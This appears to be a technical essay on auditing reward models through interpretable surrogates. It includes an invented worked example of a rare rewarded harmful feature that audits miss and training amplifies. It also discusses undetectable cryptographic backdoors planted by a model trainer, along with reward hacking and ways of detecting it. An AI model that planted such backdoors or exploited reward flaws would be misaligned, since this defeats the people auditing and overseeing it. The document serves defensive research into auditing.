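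The rewriting matters because it creates inputs that ordinary samples don't contain. For some questions about politics, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. It found this by luck, after a typo in one sampled response led it to test spelling mistakes. These lowered the reward, as did repeated words, which it tested next. It then tested extra spaces, which raised the reward.

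*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation to expose hidden preferences in language models, such as a preference for a brand. The method distils the difference between a suspect model and the model it came from into a small add-on, which amplifies the preference until it shows up in generated text. The add-on itself is not readable, and the method requires the earlier model for comparison.

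### What no set of queries can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain planted behaviour that no practical search by queries will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can add a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

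The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In effect, the altered model checks the input for a hidden, valid signature and behaves normally unless it finds one. Someone who can query both the original and the altered model has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. The proof covers any model that sorts inputs into two classes, including a reward model used to pick the better of two responses.

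If an auditor runs the same search for a surrogate on the original model and the altered one, with the same random choices, every query will almost certainly get the same answer from both, so the two surrogates will be identical. The original model has no backdoor for its surrogate to describe, so the altered model's surrogate can't describe one either. This applies to formulas, trees, programs and rubrics, as long as queries are the only source of information. Checking the surrogate against its teacher on further queries would not help, and neither would a larger budget, unless it were large enough to break the cryptography.

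Replacing the teacher with the surrogate would remove the backdoor, because the surrogate doesn't contain it. The backdoor might remain if the altered model were trained further, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors of this kind can survive further training.

The proof for queries does not apply to an auditor who has access to the weights. But for two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with the weights and the training data. To plant one, the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. One defence they suggest is for the customer to supply those numbers and require proof that the company ran the training as agreed.

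### Are real biases common enough to sample?

One could reply that these backdoors need an attacker, whereas most biases in reward models come from ordinary data and affect many responses, so ordinary queries should reveal them. There is good evidence for this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, most near the state of the art, and found that they still had well-known biases concerning length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) sampled just 50 pairs of responses and identified six ways a model might exploit one reward model. It then used these findings to fine-tune three reward models, which became more resistant to such biases on two benchmarks.

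The proof also supports the reply, because reinforcement learning queries the reward model too, with the chatbot's own responses. If no feasible search can find the secret input, training won't find it either. The backdoor would affect the chatbot only if someone with the key inserted signed inputs into the training process.

The reply is weaker for biases that are rare but not cryptographically hidden. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B showed no preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts, but a strong one on requests for how-to guides. An average over all prompts can hide a bias that is common within one topic, so whether an audit finds it depends on which topics the auditor samples.

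Training can also produce kinds of responses that an audit doesn't cover. An audit might use a few thousand existing responses, while reinforcement learning can generate far more and keeps moving towards whatever scores well. A quirk that appears in almost none of the audit's responses could become common by the end of training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap between the responses used in an audit and those a trained model produces, and warns that reducing one bias, such as a preference for length, can redirect training towards another that is correlated with it.

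Auditors can narrow the gap by training a chatbot with the reward model and collecting its responses at several stages. They can then compare the surrogate with the reward model on those responses and refit the surrogate if the two disagree.

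## A worked audit of a reward model with one rare rule

The reward model in this section is invented, and simple enough for a reader to check every step by hand. It scores a response as

R = 2h − 0.5L + 6t

Here h measures helpfulness and L measures length, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature t is 1 if the response contains something harmful, such as working instructions for a poison, and 0 otherwise. It appears in 1 of 10,000 responses from the original chatbot. All three are independent, and h and L follow a bell curve. The team doesn't know about the 6t. An auditor queries R, the teacher, and gets the surrogate

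S = 2h − 0.5L

### A nearly perfect match

The variance of R is 4 + 0.25 + 36 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 4.2536. S accounts for all of it except the last term, 0.0036, so its R² is 1 − 0.0036/4.2536, or about 0.999.

The match on preference pairs is even closer. R and S can pick different winners only if exactly one of the two responses is harmful. That happens in about 1 pair in 5,000, and the six extra points change the order in about half of those, so R and S agree on 99.99% of pairs. By comparison, OpenAI's rubrics agreed with its reward model on 76%. Someone reading S would see a reward for helpfulness and a mild penalty for length, and would have no reason to object.

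### Why the search drops the term

Real teachers are more complicated than this formula. Suppose the teacher's output also depends slightly on many other things, including formatting, so that the loss is 0.1000 with the 6t term and 0.1036 without it. The term would add four units of complexity if t were already a column in the data, and more, say seven, if t had to be built from other measurements.

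| Change to the formula | Units added | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in log loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add −0.5L to 2h | 4 | 0.3536 | 0.1036 | 0.307 |
| Add a formatting term to S | 3 | 0.1036 | 0.0836 | 0.071 |
| Add 6t to S | 7 | 0.1036 | 0.1000 | 0.005 |

The last column is PySR's score. Formatting scores 14 times as high as the harmful feature, which would score only 0.009 even at four units. PySR's default 1.5 rule would still choose S. With both extra terms the loss would be 0.0800, so the cut-off is 0.12 and S passes it.

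An auditor could ignore the score and take the most accurate formula on the list. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) chose mainly by accuracy in a few cases. Choosing this way would keep the 6t term if the search had found it, but it would also keep terms that merely fit noise.

The search can't find the term if the fitting data contain no harmful response. The chance that 10,000 random responses include at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 responses. One example is a poor basis for a term in a formula, and a 95% chance of getting at least ten takes about 157,000 responses.

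A larger sample solves only half of the problem, because the missing term adds about 0.0036 to the average loss whether the auditor has 100,000 responses or 100 million. The score therefore stays at 0.005.

### What training does to a rare bonus

Chatbot training usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original chatbot, so a small β lets the model move further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the known solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

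π0 · exp(R/β)

where π0 is its probability under the original chatbot. The six extra points multiply the weight of every harmful response by e^(6/β). At β = 1 that factor is 403, so the harmful responses have a total weight of 0.0001 × 403 = 0.0403, against 0.9999 for the rest. Their share is 0.0403/1.0402, or 3.9%. At β = 0.5 the factor is 162,755, and the share is 16.28/17.28, or 94.2%.

| β | Harmful share after training on R | Harmful share after training on S |
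|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 0.01% |

The surrogate predicts no change at any β, because t is independent of helpfulness and length.

Making a one-in-10,000 feature universal adds ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats of KL divergence and 6 points of reward. The added reward exceeds the KL penalty when 9.2β is less than 6, or β is below about 0.65. This explains the jump, since the harmful share also passes one half at about that value.

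Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, found the same pattern with a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, choosing only between the right answer and the user's. A judge model, told to reward agreement with the user, scored the answers. Its score is the reward that training would optimise, so it corresponds to R here. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The researchers used the formula, without a training run, to calculate the effect of optimising the judge's score. With β as defined here (the inverse of theirs), the error rate was 6.4% at β = 1, 12.6% at 0.5, 37.7% at 0.25 and 89.5% at 0.125.

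These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. In the invented example, only about 1 in 30,000 of the original responses are as helpful as the average response at the optimum for β = 0.5. Training also has to sample a harmful response before it can reinforce one. This is a weak safeguard, since a run that samples 200,000 responses would include about 20 harmful ones even at the original rate. Some methods deliberately look for such cases, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that puts extra emphasis on rare, high-reward outputs.

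The sign of the missing term matters. If it had been −6t, training on R at β = 1 would have cut the harmful share from 0.01% to about 0.00002%. An auditor who missed that penalty would have been too pessimistic about the teacher, which is a much safer mistake. But if the team then replaced the teacher with S, it would lose the penalty's protection.

### Small errors, large losses

To measure the damage, suppose the team's true objective is V = 2h − 0.5L − 10t. The original chatbot's average V is almost exactly 0.

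| β | Average V after training on R | Average V after training on S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.92 | 8.50 |
| 0.25 | 7.00 | 17.00 |

A policy's regret is the gap between its value and the best achievable value. At β = 0.5, the regret from training on R is about 9.4, and the team would have done better not to train at all. Yet R and V have a correlation of 0.997 on the original chatbot's responses.

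*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as this kind of situation, where a proxy reward correlates with the true one under the original policy, but optimising it produces a policy worse than the original. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drove normally. Autonomous cars trained on it blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers stuck.

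They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

gain in V / σV ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in R / σR − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

Here r is the correlation, and each σ is a standard deviation under the original policy. χ² measures how far the policy has moved, and grows very quickly when some responses become much more common. In the invented example at β = 2, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 1.92, close to the true gain of 2.11. At β = 1 the bound falls to −0.86, so it no longer rules out harm, and at β = 0.5 it is too low to be useful. A correlation of 0.997 therefore supports very little beyond light training.

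Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem makes the same dependence easier to see. It limits regret (counting the KL penalty) to

(1/2β) × (error on the sampled responses) × (coverage factor)

The error is the variance of the difference between the two rewards, and the coverage factor is at least the largest factor by which any response becomes more probable than it was in the sample. The difference between R and V has a variance of 0.0256 on ordinary responses, but at β = 0.5 training makes harmful responses 9,421 times as common. The limit is therefore at least 241, while the best achievable value in this example is 8.5. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also needs coverage terms to turn reward error into a regret guarantee. These terms are milder for a pessimistic policy than for one that takes the highest estimated reward, but a pessimistic policy is harder to implement.

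So low average error can guarantee low regret, but only if the sample covers whatever the trained policy will do.

Where an error falls in the ranking matters as well as its size. An otherwise average harmful response scores 6 under R, higher than 99.8% of ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues show, for a simplified case in which errors only reorder the responses, that errors among the highest-scoring responses dominate the outcome of training. In their calculations, a reward that ranked the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. A fidelity figure averaged over ordinary responses mostly measures accuracy on lower-scoring responses, which matter least to that outcome.

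*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether the KL penalty can contain the damage depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can get. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are not very rare, a policy can earn unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value can grow indefinitely as β shrinks.

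The error in R is bounded and therefore light-tailed. It isn't independent of V, but the last row of the table still has the same optimistic pattern. At β = 0.25 the average V recovers to 7.00, but practically every response is now harmful. V recovers only because helpfulness can rise without limit in the formula, while harm never subtracts more than 10, so a good average doesn't show that harm is rare.

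### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A better measure than R² might have caught the problem. Any such measure has to allow for rewards that look different but lead to the same behaviour.

Shaping terms are the main example. They add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ assigns each state a number called its potential. If γ = 1 and the potential is 0 at the start and 5 at the goal, a route through a state with potential 3 collects 3 and then 2 from the shaping terms, while a route through a state with potential −2 collects −2 and then 7. Both total 5 because the intermediate potentials cancel, so the shaping terms can't change which route is best. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which route is best either.

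Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance, EPIC, that ignores both kinds of difference. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. The average in brackets cancels any shaping, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

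A chatbot's response is usually a single step, so there is little to shape. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) points out that a term depending only on the prompt doesn't affect the best policy, and removes such terms by subtracting each prompt's average score. Scale does affect the policy, because doubling R at a fixed β has the same effect as halving β. In the invented example, this raises the harmful share from 3.9% to 94.2%, although EPIC puts R and 2R at distance 0. Some training recipes rescale rewards, which removes this difference.

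On ordinary responses, the EPIC distance between R and S is 0.015, so EPIC misses the rare rule too. If half of the sampled responses were harmful, the distance would be 0.47.

Gleave and colleagues built a similar trap, a reward called Mirage, for an agent that must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal.

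| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Another reward, learned by regression, trained agents almost as good as those trained on the true reward. Yet under random actions its distance from the true reward was 0.036, larger than Mirage's, so Mirage looked like the better reward on that sample. The problem with Mirage showed up in the mixture of expert and random actions because the expert went round the wall and the random actions then strayed from the expert's path.

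EPIC's regret bound contains a constant K for how many times more often the best policies make any transition than the sample does. With no KL penalty, the best policy for R would be harmful every time, so K would be at least 10,000 and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC for failing to bound regret as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies. The paper proposes a family of distances that give both upper and lower bounds on this fraction. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. For a larger task, the distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for a reward and its exact opposite. The ranking was still right, but the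 estimates were too noisy to reveal a single rare rule.

### Weighting the fit by harm

An auditor can make the search more sensitive to harmful responses by counting each one w times in the loss. Leaving out 6t then adds 0.0036·w to the loss. When w is about 12, the harmful feature and the formatting term score the same. When w is 100, the harmful feature scores 0.22 and the formatting term 0.015, so the search includes 6t.

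This takes almost no computing, but someone needs a way to recognise harmful responses before knowing how the teacher treats them. A general classifier for dangerous content might work if t falls within its categories. A weight has no effect if the sample contains no harmful responses, which happens 37% of the time with a sample of 10,000. If the sample contains just one, a weight of 100 makes the search fit every peculiarity of that response. Auditors would do better to collect or write a few hundred responses in each category they worry about and add them to the fitting data.

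### Searching for disagreement

An auditor who doesn't know what t might be can look for the inputs on which R and S differ most. The simplest way is to score a large sample with both and sort by the difference. Ordinary errors have a typical size of √0.1 = 0.32, and the largest among 30,000 responses would be around 1.3 if they follow a bell curve. The error on harmful responses is about 6, so the three expected in the sample would be at the top of the list, and the auditor would need to read only a handful of the 30,000 responses.

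Sorting by the teacher's score alone works less well. Among a million responses, the 1,000 highest-scoring would include about 40 of the 100 harmful ones, along with more than 900 good answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It trains a "Hacker" to produce high-reward responses. Many of these deserve their scores, so a separate "Auditor" uses the reward model's internal activity to identify the exploits.

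Sorting can find a feature only if the sample contains it. A search that edits its inputs can go beyond the sample, but it may find irrelevant inputs. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring strings of text, which took eight hours on one H100 chip. The best string scored 1.9 points above the original chatbot's average, but it was so improbable that producing it every time would mean a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from that chatbot. The extra reward would outweigh the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.0014. The harmful feature in the invented example requires only 9.2 nats, so an auditor should rank findings by reward per nat as well as by total reward.

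A disagreement search can also get stuck on the first large difference it finds, and it cannot detect the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. Even when it succeeds, it returns only examples, and a person still has to work out what they have in common.

### Sampling from a policy trained on the teacher

Training a policy on R is an effective way to search for harmful responses. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, an auditor needs about 30,000 responses from the original chatbot, but only 76 from a policy trained on R at β = 1, and two at β = 0.5.

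These responses also fix the selection problem. If half the fitting data came from the policy trained at β = 1, about 1.9% of the responses would be harmful, and leaving out 6t would raise the loss from 0.10 to 0.80. The term would score 0.30, far more than formatting. The auditor can still recover the original frequency by reweighting each response by how much training changed its probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses this technique, importance sampling, because ordinary sampling fails for very rare events.

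Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the idea on a judge that graded medical notes for completeness and gave too much credit to notes with invented vital signs. They had a language model revise the judge's rubric after reading eight notes with reference scores, then trained a note-writing model on the revised judge. After training, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the eight notes came from the original model, but only one did when they came from a model trained on the flawed judge. Another language model supplied the reference scores in place of physicians.

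This method requires a full training run, although a team that has already trained its chatbot on R will have the responses. It can also miss a rule that another rule overshadows. Suppose R also gave 4 points for a second one-in-10,000 feature that can't occur together with the first. At β = 0.5, the second feature would appear in 23% of responses on its own, but in only 1.7% when R also rewards the first. In one of Dandapanthula and colleagues' simulations, the judge scored four bad outputs too highly, by different amounts. Samples from the trained policy revealed the worst one, but most of the regret remained.

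Their preferred method, envelope sampling, draws from the trained policy but keeps a larger share of the responses that are still rare under it. It removed nearly all the regret in that simulation. In the trivia task, collecting every answer that needed a label took about 450 draws with envelope sampling, compared with 1,055 from the trained policy and more than 14,000 from the original model. It had no advantage on the medical notes, where it had four severe cases and the trained policy had one. Its guarantee assumes that the judge is not too far from the true reward, which an auditor usually can't check.

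### Training a policy on each and comparing them

The most direct test of a surrogate is to train one policy on R and another on S, then see whether they differ. It matters which reward does the scoring. At β = 0.5, the averages are:

| | Scored by R | Scored by S | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on R | 14.15 | 8.50 | 94.2% |
| Policy trained on S | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0.01% |

S gives both policies the same score, even though one is harmful almost every time. Scoring them with R shows the difference, and sorting the first policy's responses by R − S shows where it comes from.

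The test needs two training runs, and preferably more. Training is partly random, so the auditor needs a second run on R to learn how much two policies differ when the reward is the same. At β = 2, the harmful shares are 0.20% and 0.01%, so 5,000 responses from each policy would include about ten harmful ones from one policy and perhaps one or none from the other. That difference would be too small to notice in the average score.

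Gleave and colleagues list two ways that comparing trained policies can mislead. Training may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward, making equivalent rewards appear different. Different rewards can also appear equivalent. If the user ranks three options A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, agents trained on either ranking go to A, and the mistake shows up only when A is out of reach. For a chatbot, the test prompts should therefore resemble those used in the real training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted the results of training much better than its accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark.

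Hamidieh and colleagues preview the policy that a new reward would produce, without training it. They approximate it by combining the probabilities of several policies already trained on other rewards, and choose the weights by scoring a small calibration set with the new reward. For one large reward model, the preview was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. With policies trained offline on fixed pairs of responses, however, the preview often earned a similar reward but behaved differently. It was closer than the untrained model to the trained policy in only 13 of 32 cases.

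They haven't tested whether the preview can predict rare failures that don't appear in the calibration set. In the invented example, a calibration set of 2,000 ordinary responses would have an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones. In that case, R and S would agree on the score of every response in the set, and the preview would predict the same policy for both.
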